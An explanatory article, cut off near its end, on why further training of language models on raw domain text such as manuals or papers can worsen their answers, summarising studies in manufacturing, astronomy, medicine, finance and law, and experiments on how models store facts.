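# Why fine-tuning a language model on raw domain text can make its answers worse

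## What does further training on raw text do to a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text comes next, and it can write whole answers by repeating that step. Training stores information in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that it adjusts. Organisations that need a model for a specialised field, such as pump maintenance or tax law, often take an existing model and train it further on papers, manuals and standards. These documents are called raw domain text when they are used as they are, without anyone turning them into questions, answers or tasks. After this training, the model sometimes answers questions about the field worse than it did before.

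### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any stretch of text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "that" 0.08.

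In training, the text itself supplies the right answer. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that token is "all", the loss is 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. For a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the training loss is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

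An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Each update uses a batch of text. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models on Wikipedia articles in batches of 256, with a starting learning rate of 0.00003.

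An epoch is one pass through the whole corpus. When the corpus is small, people may train for many epochs (Jiang and colleagues used ten for their 7-billion-parameter model). This risks overfitting, where the model fits the training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting unseen text from the same field. To detect overfitting, researchers hold some text out of training and compute the same average on it, called the validation loss. They often report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means that it predicts every token with certainty.

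The learning rate matters more in further training than one might expect. Pretraining usually ends with a low rate, and people who continue it often raise the rate again. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, raised it for a 410-million-parameter model. The loss first rose on both the old and the new text, and the model improved on the new text only later. A short run might therefore stop while the model is still worse on both. Their new corpus, however, held 297 billion tokens, far more than any collection of manuals.

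### Completing text and answering questions

A base model has had only this next-token training, so it treats a request as text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook's chapter on post-training, reprint an early example in which the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. The model outputs another request of the same kind, about the theory of gravity. That is a sensible continuation, since lists of such requests exist, but nobody asking the question would want it.

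An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers requests. Developers usually add a stage that trains on people's preferences between responses. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, measured what these stages add. On IFEval, a test of whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.6 and the instruction-tuned version 85.3. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the two were about level, at 31.5 and 29.7. The IFEval gap was smaller for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 57.2 before tuning and 80.7 after. In both families, the later stages did far more for instruction following than for science knowledge.

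Two kinds of further training correspond to these two kinds of model. Continued pretraining applies the next-token loss to new unlabelled text, exactly as before. Supervised fine-tuning trains on pairs of prompts and desired responses. It also predicts tokens, but by convention it counts only the response. With a question q and an answer a of |a| tokens, the loss that Jiang and colleagues used is:

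$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t}\log P(a_t \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

In instruction tuning, the model usually receives the question as input but isn't trained to predict it. Some researchers depart from this convention. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes giving the prompt tokens their own weight in the loss, which is zero in the usual practice.

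People call both procedures "fine-tuning". Padmanabhan and colleagues, for instance, use "standard finetuning" for next-token training on whole documents, which is continued pretraining by the definition above. They apply it to instruction-tuned models because adapting the base model would mean repeating the long and expensive later stages of training afterwards. A team that wants to train a downloaded chat model on its own manuals is in the same position.

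Either procedure can change every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small correction for each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. LoRA limits what training can adjust, but it does not change which tokens are scored.

### One fact in two forms

Suppose a pump manual gives the torque for some bolts, and someone has also written the same fact as a question and answer. For simplicity, we count each word, number, unit and full stop as one token.

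| | Sentence in the manual | Question with its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Tighten the cover bolts of the P-40 pump to 85 N·m." | "What torque do the cover bolts of the P-40 pump need?" "85 N·m" |
| Tokens in the loss | All twelve, from "Tighten" to the full stop | "85", "N·m" and the marker that ends the answer |
| Text in front of "85" | "Tighten the cover bolts of the P-40 pump to" | The whole question |

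In the manual's sentence, two of the twelve terms in the average concern the torque. The other ten train the model to predict that a maintenance instruction might open with "Tighten", that "bolts" follows "cover", and so on, which is useful for imitating manuals. The update raises the probability of "85" after the words "Tighten the cover bolts of the P-40 pump to", which no user types. Whether "85" also becomes more likely after a question depends on how well the model generalizes from one wording to another, which the loss does not measure.

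In the manual, another instruction follows the full stop, so the loss rewards the model for continuing. The manual contains no question followed by an answer, so no update trains the model to answer one. In the supervised example, every scored token trains the model to answer a question, including the end marker, which trains it to stop once it has answered.

Training on the manual neither rewards nor penalizes answering a question, because the loss only measures how well the model predicts the manual's text. But the model uses the same weights to reply to a user, so updates made for one task can disturb the other. Jiang and colleagues found that their models had trouble keeping to the question-and-answer format after several epochs on raw documents, so they mixed 64 question-answer pairs into the documents to prevent this. They mention the problem only in a footnote and give no measurement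 of it, but a team that trained on the documents alone would have faced the full problem.

Raw texts differ in how much practice they give a model at answering questions. Jurafsky and Martin note that large web corpora contain natural question-answer pairs, for example in lists of frequently asked questions, which helps explain why base models can answer some questions at all. A manual with a good troubleshooting chapter also gives some practice, but a collection of technical standards gives almost none.

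### Why people expected raw text to help

Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, which is itself training on raw text. To predict the last words of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf", a model has to have stored who wrote the book. It was therefore reasonable to expect that training a model on more text about pumps would store more facts about pumps in it.

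There was also good experimental support. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining RoBERTa, a language-understanding model of the time, separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They called this domain-adaptive pretraining. Each corpus held between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and the model went through it once. They then tested the adapted models on eight classification tasks, two for each domain.

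Most scores rose after further training on text from the task's own field. On ChemProt, where the model classifies relations between chemicals and proteins, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) rose from 81.9 to 84.2. On ACL-ARC, where the model identifies why one paper cites another, it rose from 63.0 to 75.4, though the test set has only 139 items and results varied considerably between runs. Sorting news articles by topic did not improve. When the researchers instead adapted the model to an unrelated field as a control, the ChemProt score fell to 79.4, so the gain came from training on text from the right field and not from more training alone.

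The way these models did their tasks does not carry over to models that write answers. RoBERTa learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. For every task, Gururangan and colleagues put a new classification layer on top of the model and fine-tuned the whole model on labelled examples, from about 500 to more than 115,000, which taught it the form of the output for that task. Training on raw text could not damage a habit of answering questions, because the model had none, and if it disturbed anything else, supervised training on the exact task came afterwards.

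In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) ran both kinds of test on LLaMA-7B, a generative model, after continued pretraining on raw biomedical abstracts. The extra pretraining raised the average biomedical score from 64.2 to 66.5 when the model was then fine-tuned on each task, much as the 2020 results would predict, but lowered it from 44.2 to 41.7 when the model was only prompted. The drop is modest, but it matters because nearly everyone now uses language models by prompting them.

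### Four meanings of "worse"

A team that finds its model worse after training may have observed any of these:

- The loss on held-out text of the field has gone up, so the model predicts the field's own documents less well.
- The model gets fewer questions about the field right.
- Its free-form answers have deteriorated. They may be too short, ignore part of the request or run on into more document text, even where the fact in them is correct.
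- Its scores outside the field have dropped, for instance in mathematics, coding or general instruction following.

The loss takes very little compute to measure, but it is a poor proxy for the quality of a model's answers. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 0.1 billion parameters further on medical web text. Perplexity on held-out medical text fell from 27.3 early in the run to 13.6 at the end. Average accuracy on three sets of medical questions was 29.9% before this training and 30.0% near its end. These scores are close to guessing, so they had little room to fall, but they could have risen and stayed flat instead. Even when task scores do improve, they may not improve in step with the loss. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports medical perplexity that fell steadily throughout training while scores on medical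 tasks first dropped and then recovered. Stopping such a run during the drop would leave a model that is worse at medical tasks than it was before training, despite its lower perplexity.

Further training on a field's text can raise the model's loss on that text without hurting its performance on the field's tasks. In the RoBERTa experiments, the loss on news text rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16, but average performance did not fall on either news task.

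Fine-tuning can damage a model's written answers much more than its multiple-choice scores. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the evaluator only compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, so the model never has to write anything. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 short question-answer pairs and then ran five general benchmarks. Performance fell mainly on the four that require a written answer, and far less on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that the study scored by the probability of the options. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the original models had written about 340 in reply to general instructions, and the fine-tuned models gave much shorter answers. The training data was question-answer pairs, not raw text, so the experiment is not evidence about training on manuals, but it does show that a multiple-choice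 test can miss most of what a user would complain about.

A single training run can improve a model's performance in the field while weakening its other abilities. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B for one epoch on 5,000 synthetic news-style passages. Its accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 15.5% to 40.9%, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 80.7 to 65.8, and a mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5. The passages described invented changes in the world, so the model had an unusual amount to learn from them. Training on biomedical documents raised accuracy less, from 70.2% to 77.4%, and caused smaller losses elsewhere.

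Further training on domain text does not always improve a model in that domain and weaken it elsewhere. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), which built its training questions from transcribed speech, accuracy fell by 1.93 points on domain benchmarks and by 0.98 on MMLU, a test of general ability. A team that tested only general ability would have seen a drop about half as large as the one in the domain. With the news passages, testing only the domain would have led a team to report a success.

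## How much worse do the answers get?

Researchers have reported effects ranging from a collapse in the quality of written answers to a loss too small to measure, and some models improve. The worst reported result comes from engineering, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

### A collapse in additive manufacturing

In *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing*, Sagor, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could answer engineers' questions about additive manufacturing, the family of methods that includes 3D printing. They collected about 600 documents: some 250 research articles, 150 process guidelines, 120 material datasheets, 50 standards and operating procedures, and 30 book chapters. They converted the documents to plain text, removed duplicates and stray formatting, and trained LLaMA-3-8B on the result. Their settings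 list nine epochs, with early stopping if the validation loss got worse. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each.

Four researchers wrote 200 test questions, on topics ranging from the usual layer height in a common printing process to the effect of nozzle shape on extrusion. Four experts compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, and judged the trained model's answer more accurate in 5.6% of comparisons and more relevant in 32.5%. They also rated the trained model's answers without comparing them to the original's, and found 31.8% understandable and 8.5% suitable for real use.

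The 5.6% is the share of pairwise comparisons that the trained model won. The original model won the other 94.4%, but it won only 24.5% when the experts compared it with a system that retrieves documents, because that opponent was stronger. A model whose answers are always slightly worse than its opponent's would win 0% of comparisons, even if every answer were acceptable. So the 5.6% shows how consistently the experts preferred the original model, but not how many of the trained model's answers were correct.

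The 31.8% is a better measure of how bad the answers were, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with another model. A model that had only got some facts wrong would still write clear sentences. There is no matching figure for the original model, which Sagor and colleagues describe only as pretrained LLaMA-3-8B. If they mean the base version, it probably wrote some confusing answers even before they trained it further.

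Sagor and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted or lost general reasoning ability, and they cite earlier work in support. They tested neither explanation:

- They show no loss curves, which could reveal overfitting.
- They ran no general benchmark, which could reveal a loss of reasoning.
- They did not train a second model on the same material in a structured form, such as questions and answers, so they cannot show that the raw form of the text was to blame.

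The team's learning rate makes the result harder to explain. They used one millionth, a twentieth of the rate in the full fine-tuning runs described below, although people usually train LoRA at higher rates than full fine-tuning. At such a low rate the adapter may hardly have changed the model, so the result may well come from a fault elsewhere, such as in how the team prompted it. The paper also describes the training inconsistently. The methods section says the model learned to respond to questions, but the list of limitations says the training data was raw text without question-answer pairs. The study is fair warning that a project like this can fail badly, but it is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

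### Two separate losses in astronomy

An older series of astronomy models shows much more clearly where benchmark points are lost. In January 2024, *AstroLLaMA-Chat* reported "notable improvements" in specialised understanding after further training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of astronomy papers, though full benchmarking was still in progress. *AstroMLab 2* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that the model did worse than the original LLaMA-2 model on a test of 4,425 multiple-choice questions.

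The questions came from 885 review articles and were about as hard as a general exam in an astrophysics PhD programme. Each had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Pan and colleagues also trained two newer models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for one epoch on the same kind of excerpts. They trained another copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on machine-written summaries of whole papers. All of these started as base models, so each needed chat training after the astronomy text. The team reused about 30,000 conversations from *AstroLLaMA-Chat* for this, only a third of them about astronomy.

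They asked the questions in three ways. In the most natural, the chat version of the model explained its reasoning and then named an option. In the second, a program gave the chat version a question and its options, followed by "Answer:", and checked which of A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability as the next token. The third was the same test on the base version, which had no chat training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

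| Model | Chat version, written answer | Chat version, most probable letter | Base version, most probable letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, original | 50.3 | 62.6 | 51.3 |
| Trained on excerpts | 41.4 | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, original | 72.9 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Trained on excerpts | 61.8 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| Trained on summaries | 69.0 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, original | 70.7 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
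| Trained on excerpts | 64.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 |

The base versions show the effect of continued pretraining alone. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.0 points, the 8-billion-parameter model stayed level and the 70-billion-parameter model gained 2.1. With this many questions, chance alone moves a score by about 0.7 points, so the changes of 0.1 and 0.3 in the 8-billion-parameter models are too small to distinguish from chance. The 70-billion-parameter model's gain is small but probably real.

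The written answers look much worse. Before chat training, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on excerpts was level with the original and the largest model was 2.1 points ahead, so the astronomy text had not lowered either score. After chat training, they were 11.1 and 6.0 points behind. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta gave its own chat versions far more extensive later training than 30,000 conversations. But any team that starts from a base model has to match that training somehow. Pan and colleagues report that the problem went away when they enlarged the chat-training set to about 50 million questions and answers from the astronomy literature.

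The largest model had not lost its knowledge of astronomy, either. After chat training, it still picked the right letter 75.4% of the time, 4.0 points more often than the original chat model. When it had to write out an answer, it scored only 64.7%, which was worse than the original, so the comparison depends on the form of the test.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, most of the loss occurred before chat training. Pan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but they also found that automatic cleaning of the papers' source files had left poor-quality text, and their results don't separate the effects of the two. An earlier version, trained with LoRA on abstracts alone, had lost about as much, scoring 43.5% as a base model.

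The group's next models, AstroSage, changed most of this recipe. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, in astronomy. The corpus combined about 250,000 preprints with nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and a set of textbooks. The team left out the review articles behind the benchmark questions so the model could not simply recall them. The broader mix seems to have helped. In preliminary tests, Pan and colleagues had found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on cleaner full texts of the papers did not make it better than the original, but adding other carefully chosen astronomy material did.

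*AstroMLab 4* (2025) scaled this up to 70 billion parameters and reports scores at the top of the astronomy benchmark. The team trained for 2.5 epochs, mixing in a fresh sample of general web text in each epoch, then applied supervised fine-tuning and model merging. The continued pretraining alone took about 168,000 GPU-hours, against roughly 2,000 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The AstroSage models show that further training in astronomy can work, but the team made so many changes together that it is unclear which one a smaller team should copy.

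### Medical models against their own originals

Medicine has many more specialised models, and their developers usually report gains. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) checked these claims by comparing seven medical language models with the exact models they came from on 13 sets of medical exam questions.

A model's score can change with the wording of the prompt, and the best wording often differs between models. Jeong and colleagues therefore tried up to 110 combinations of prompt layout and worked examples for each model, using questions outside the test set, and kept the best one. They also resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how much of each difference in score could be due to chance. They counted a model as winning on a question set only if the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the other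 model was entirely above zero.

With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of these contests, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

The researchers then repeated the comparison in a way closer to common practice. They chose the prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to the original, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win. With no worked examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.4% to 70.5%, although the models' weights were the same. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, one pair of preferred prompts differs mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

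The extended study also shows how much of the loss comes from how the models answer and how much from what they know. Normally the models had to write an answer that matched the correct one. When the researchers restricted them to the option letters, the medical models' losses on exam questions (without worked examples) fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and their wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on all eight sets of questions about clinical notes when it could write freely, and it often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. Restricted to letters, it won on four sets and lost on three. Its developers had given few details of how to prompt it, which may explain part of the trouble.

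Some of the medical models had also trained on conversations or exam questions. The next table covers the four that trained mainly on research articles, though the two Meditron models also trained on clinical guidelines. It counts the question sets on which each model beat, tied with or lost to its original model. For the last column, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on that set's training questions, which they could do for four sets.

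| Medical model | Prompted with three examples, 13 sets | After fine-tuning on questions, 4 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | 0 won, 3 tied, 10 lost | 3 won, 1 tied, 0 lost |
| Meditron-70B | 0 won, 9 tied, 4 lost | 3 won, 1 tied, 0 lost |
| BioMistral-7B | 6 won, 7 tied, 0 lost | 2 won, 2 tied, 0 lost |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | 0 won, 1 tied, 12 lost | 3 won, 1 tied, 0 lost |

BioMedGPT-LM-7B had scored lower than its original model on 12 of 13 question sets, but after fine-tuning on questions it scored higher on three of four. The medical text had evidently taught it something that it could not use when prompted before fine-tuning. Cheng, Huang and Wei found the same pattern in LLaMA-7B. The benefit is modest, though, averaging 1.6 points of accuracy over the originals across all the medical models that Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned on exam questions. On questions about clinical notes,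 nine in ten comparisons after fine-tuning were ties.

The gains may be small partly because the original models had already been trained on much of the material. Most of the medical corpora came from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature that is also common in general pretraining data. A company's unpublished manuals would at least be new to the model.

### Gains from German medical text

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, used a corpus that was both large and less familiar to their models. They trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for one pass over 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They saved 18 checkpoints and merged each one with the original model to restore the ability to follow instructions. All results in this subsection are for merged models.

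They tracked two things. One was accuracy on multiple-choice medical exams in German. The other was how often GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, preferred a checkpoint's written answers to those of the original model, on 216 medical prompts. To compare how fast the two improved, they fitted this curve to each:

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)\left(1 - e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

Here x is the number of training tokens so far, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the score settles, and τ measures how slowly it gets there. The model has made 90% of its total gain when e^(−x/τ) = 0.1, or x = τ ln 10 ≈ 2.3τ.

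The preference scores reached that point after a median of 1.7 billion tokens and exam accuracy after 3.5 billion. This suggests that a model can sound like an expert before it knows much more. In the judge's more detailed ratings, helpfulness, clarity and engagement also levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept rising to the end of training. The mix of tokens in the models' answers, which can be measured without a judge, also changed early, completing 90% of its shift after a median of 1.9 billion tokens.

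The difference in speed is not firmly established. Two of the exam curves were too flat or noisy to fit, which left six models to compare. Preference settled before exam scores in five of the six, but a significance test gave p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval for the typical gap runs from −0.3 to 3.9 billion tokens.

Not every model improved, either. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored slightly below its original on the exams, and the AI judge slightly preferred the original of the largest Qwen3 model. The researchers also used 180 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which answers are graded for content using physicians' scoring guides. Only two of the eight models scored above their originals there, the same two that had the clearest exam gains. Several more would have counted as successes by the AI judge's preferences.

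### What separates the losses from the gains

The most visible difference between the studies is corpus size. If the 600 manufacturing documents averaged 10,000 tokens each, they came to 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the German corpus. On the fitted curves, exam accuracy has barely begun to rise at that size. But these studies don't show that more text would have kept the manufacturing model from getting worse, because none of them trained the same model on a small and a large corpus from one source. A large corpus isn't enough by itself either, since the astronomy excerpts came from several hundred thousand papers and the 7-billion-parameter model still got worse.

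There is better evidence for the choice of text. An earlier study, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), describes how the German corpus was filtered. A language model labelled about 260,000 web pages as medical or not, with instructions to accept only scientific, well-structured text. A small classifier trained on those labels then kept 7.3 million of 428 million pages. To test whether the filtering helped, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the medical text and, separately, on an equally large random sample of German web pages, less than 1% of which was medical.

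The original model averaged 59.1% on the German medical exams. Training on random web pages raised this to 61.7%, and training on medical pages raised it to 64.9%, both before any merging. So almost half of the gain might have come from training on any decent German text. Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even the medical pages' advantage is somewhat uncertain. These results also show that training on raw text doesn't have to lower exam scores, even in a model that was already instruction-tuned. However, web pages differ from manuals and may include more explanations and answered questions.

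Continued pretraining seems to damage larger models less, but it doesn't always help them more. In astronomy, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model's score by 7.0 points and raised the 70-billion-parameter model's by 2.1, though the two runs used different settings. Meditron-7B scored lower than its original model on ten sets of exam questions, and Meditron-70B did so on four. In the earlier German study, however, the medical text added 6.6 points to Mistral-7B's score and only 1.6 to that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which had started 22 points higher and had less to learn.

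A model can improve on one form of question and get worse on another, as the largest astronomy model did. After merging, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 74.9% on the medical exams, up from 71.9%, but an AI judge preferred the original's written answers. The merged Mistral-7B's exam average also rose, from 49.7% to 56.5%, and the judge preferred its written answers to the original's. But when Doll and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check 216 of those answers for specific faults, it found that 207 switched between languages unprompted, compared with 12 before the training.

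## Why can a model that has absorbed a text fail to answer questions about it?

Training on raw text can make a model worse at answering questions, even when it has the information it needs. The model can also learn a fact in a form that lets it recite the document but not answer a question about it. Both problems produce poor answers, but training the model on questions and answers can fix the first and may do nothing for the second.

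### A weakened habit of answering

Cheng and colleagues, whose biomedical model did worse when prompted but better when fine-tuned, repeated the LLaMA-7B experiment with financial news and US court opinions. They also tested what the models knew about biomedicine and law by giving them the start of a text and comparing the probabilities of several continuations. The table gives average scores before and after training on raw text.

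| Field | When prompted | After fine-tuning on each task | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 44.2 → 41.7 | 64.2 → 66.5 | 36.5 → 36.9 |
| Finance | 58.6 → 57.6 | 79.9 → 80.9 | no probe |
| Law | 34.2 → 35.0 | 42.0 → 45.4 | 45.0 → 45.6 |

Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that raw text "drastically hurts" the model's ability to answer when prompted. Average scores changed less than that suggests, and the law average rose, but scores on some tasks fell sharply. On PubMedQA, where each question comes with the passage needed to answer it, the score fell from 59.6 to 52.6. On ChemProt it fell from 31.4 to 26.6, although the prompt contained 13 worked examples. The score on medical exam questions, which the model had to answer from its weights, fell by only one point. The biggest drop was therefore on a task that supplied the relevant text, which suggests a problem with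 answering rather than memory. A 13-billion-parameter version lost more on average, falling from 48.6 to 44.7.

The evidence that the models gained knowledge is weaker. The probe scores rose by 0.4 and 0.6 points, which could easily be noise. Nearly all of the biomedical gain after fine-tuning came from one task, judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing, where the score rose from 55.4 to 65.6. None of the other four tasks improved by more than 0.8 points. In law, the whole gain came from sorting Supreme Court opinions by issue. The models evidently learned something useful from the raw text, but their scores on these tasks don't show that they stored many new facts.

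Cheng and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because text from a single field offers too narrow a range of inputs and outputs. To check this, they searched each corpus for a sentence that starts with a word such as "What" or "How" and ends in a question mark, followed by another sentence. Such pairs made up 490 of every million tokens in general web text, 237 in the financial news, 22.5 in the biomedical abstracts and 0.8 in the court opinions.

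A shortage of questions in the corpus may contribute to the damage, but something else about the biomedical abstracts must have mattered too. If the number of questions decided the outcome, the legal model should have suffered most, but its average score rose. It rose mainly because the model got better at spotting unfair terms of service, while its score on the Supreme Court task fell from 28.3 to 25.0 when prompted. On BoolQ, a general test of yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, all three models got worse, but the legal model fell only from 55.7 to 51.0, while the biomedical model fell to 42.6. The biomedical abstracts are short and very uniform, for example, but nobody tested whether that was the reason.

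### Adding exercises to the documents

Cheng and colleagues tried to repair the habit by adding exercises to each document, which they call turning it into a reading-comprehension text. They did not need a second language model to write the exercises. A program searched the document for connecting words and filled in templates:

- Where "Therefore" joins two sentences, the exercise asks whether the first implies the second, and the answer is yes.
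- Where "due to" appears, the exercise asks for the cause.
- Where the text has "is defined as", the exercise asks for a definition.
- The document's title serves as the answer to a request for a summary.

Other templates ask the model to write a sentence containing given technical terms, or to complete the article. The researchers also reworded the templates and swapped questions with answers for variety. On average, each document yielded about two exercises. The method is crude. In one published legal example, an answer breaks off at "Shirley E." because the program treated the full stop after the initial as the end of a sentence.

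They also mixed in general instructions (instruction-tuning data on many subjects). The main improvement they report therefore reflects both changes, but they trained enough versions of the model to separate their effects. All the scores below come from prompting.

| Further training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
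| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Reading-comprehension texts | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| Reading-comprehension texts and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

In finance, the full recipe improved on the original model by 4.8 points, while training on general instructions without any financial text improved on it by 3.6. In law, the gains were 4.3 and 3.6 points. Most of the improvement in these two fields could therefore have come from ordinary instruction tuning, which LLaMA-7B had never had. In biomedicine, however, general instructions alone left the model slightly below the original.

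The fairest way to measure the exercises' effect is to compare the two mixtures that contain both documents and general instructions. Replacing raw text with reading-comprehension texts added 2.5 points in biomedicine, 1.7 in finance and 3.8 in law. Part of this gain may come from practice at the kinds of task used in the tests, many of which involve sorting text into categories. When the researchers removed the only exercises that practised sorting, biomedical scores fell noticeably, although those exercises were a small share of the total.

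Training on raw legal text seemed harmless when the researchers compared it with no training, but adding the text to general instructions lowered the score from 37.8 to 34.7. A team that trains on raw text and sees no change in its scores may be missing a gain it could have had from instructions alone.

### Facts that the model can recite but not use

A model that knows how to answer questions can still fail on questions about a document it has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models*, using invented people so that they could control everything the model had read. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 people, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. One person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996 and worked for Meta Platforms. They trained small GPT-2-style models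 from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

After training on the biographies, the models predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, they answered nearly every question about the half of the people in the fine-tuning set, but averaged 9.7% accuracy on questions about the other half. Birth dates, which came straight after the name in the biographies, raised that average with a score of 33%, and the other facts scored much lower. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, failed in the same way after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

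Accuracy on the held-out people rose from 9.7% to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Accuracy was 41% when only the wording varied across the five, and 70% when only the sentence order did, so order mattered at least as much as wording.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. In a model trained on one biography per person, a classifier could name the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In a model trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could name the employer almost perfectly before any of the facts appeared.

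The model trained on one biography per person had apparently linked an employer such as Meta to the combination of the person's name, birth date, birth city, subject and university, which all came earlier in the text. That is enough to predict the next word of the biography, which is all the training loss measures, but a question contains only the name. With varied biographies, only the name reliably comes before the employer, so the model has to link the two directly.

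A pump manual is like the single biography. It may state a torque only once, halfway through a procedure, after several steps that identify the pump and the job. Training for more epochs repeats the same words in the same order, and the result after the 1,350 passes suggests that this won't solve the problem.

Mixing questions into the original training also helped. When the models trained on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people, they correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even with one biography per person. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, the figure was 77.7%. However, the training data contained four question-and-answer entries for every biography, so it was very different from a collection of manuals with a few questions added.

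Forgetting does not explain the failure, because accuracy improved only slightly when the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, for the question stage.

In practice, people fine-tune models already trained on text about many subjects in many wordings, which may have taught the models to store facts in a way that helps them answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li found some support for this when they added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people to the training data and fine-tuned only on questions about those people. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. But general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the varied text apparently has to resemble the text the model must learn from. It is unclear whether a pretrained model was trained on enough varied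 maintenance instructions to benefit.

### The same problem with real documents

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested pretrained models on 12 computer science papers, 12 US appeal court opinions and 12 medical case reports, all published after the models' training data ended. In one experiment, they resumed the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B, an open base model, repeatedly showing it these documents alongside general text. They then asked it to complete statements based on sentences in the documents and to answer multiple-choice questions on the same facts.

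The model became much better at continuing the documents but only slightly better at answering questions about them. The average log-probability of the correct ending rose from −16.30 to −10.00, which makes a typical ending about 500 times more probable. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose only from 34.3% to 37.2%.

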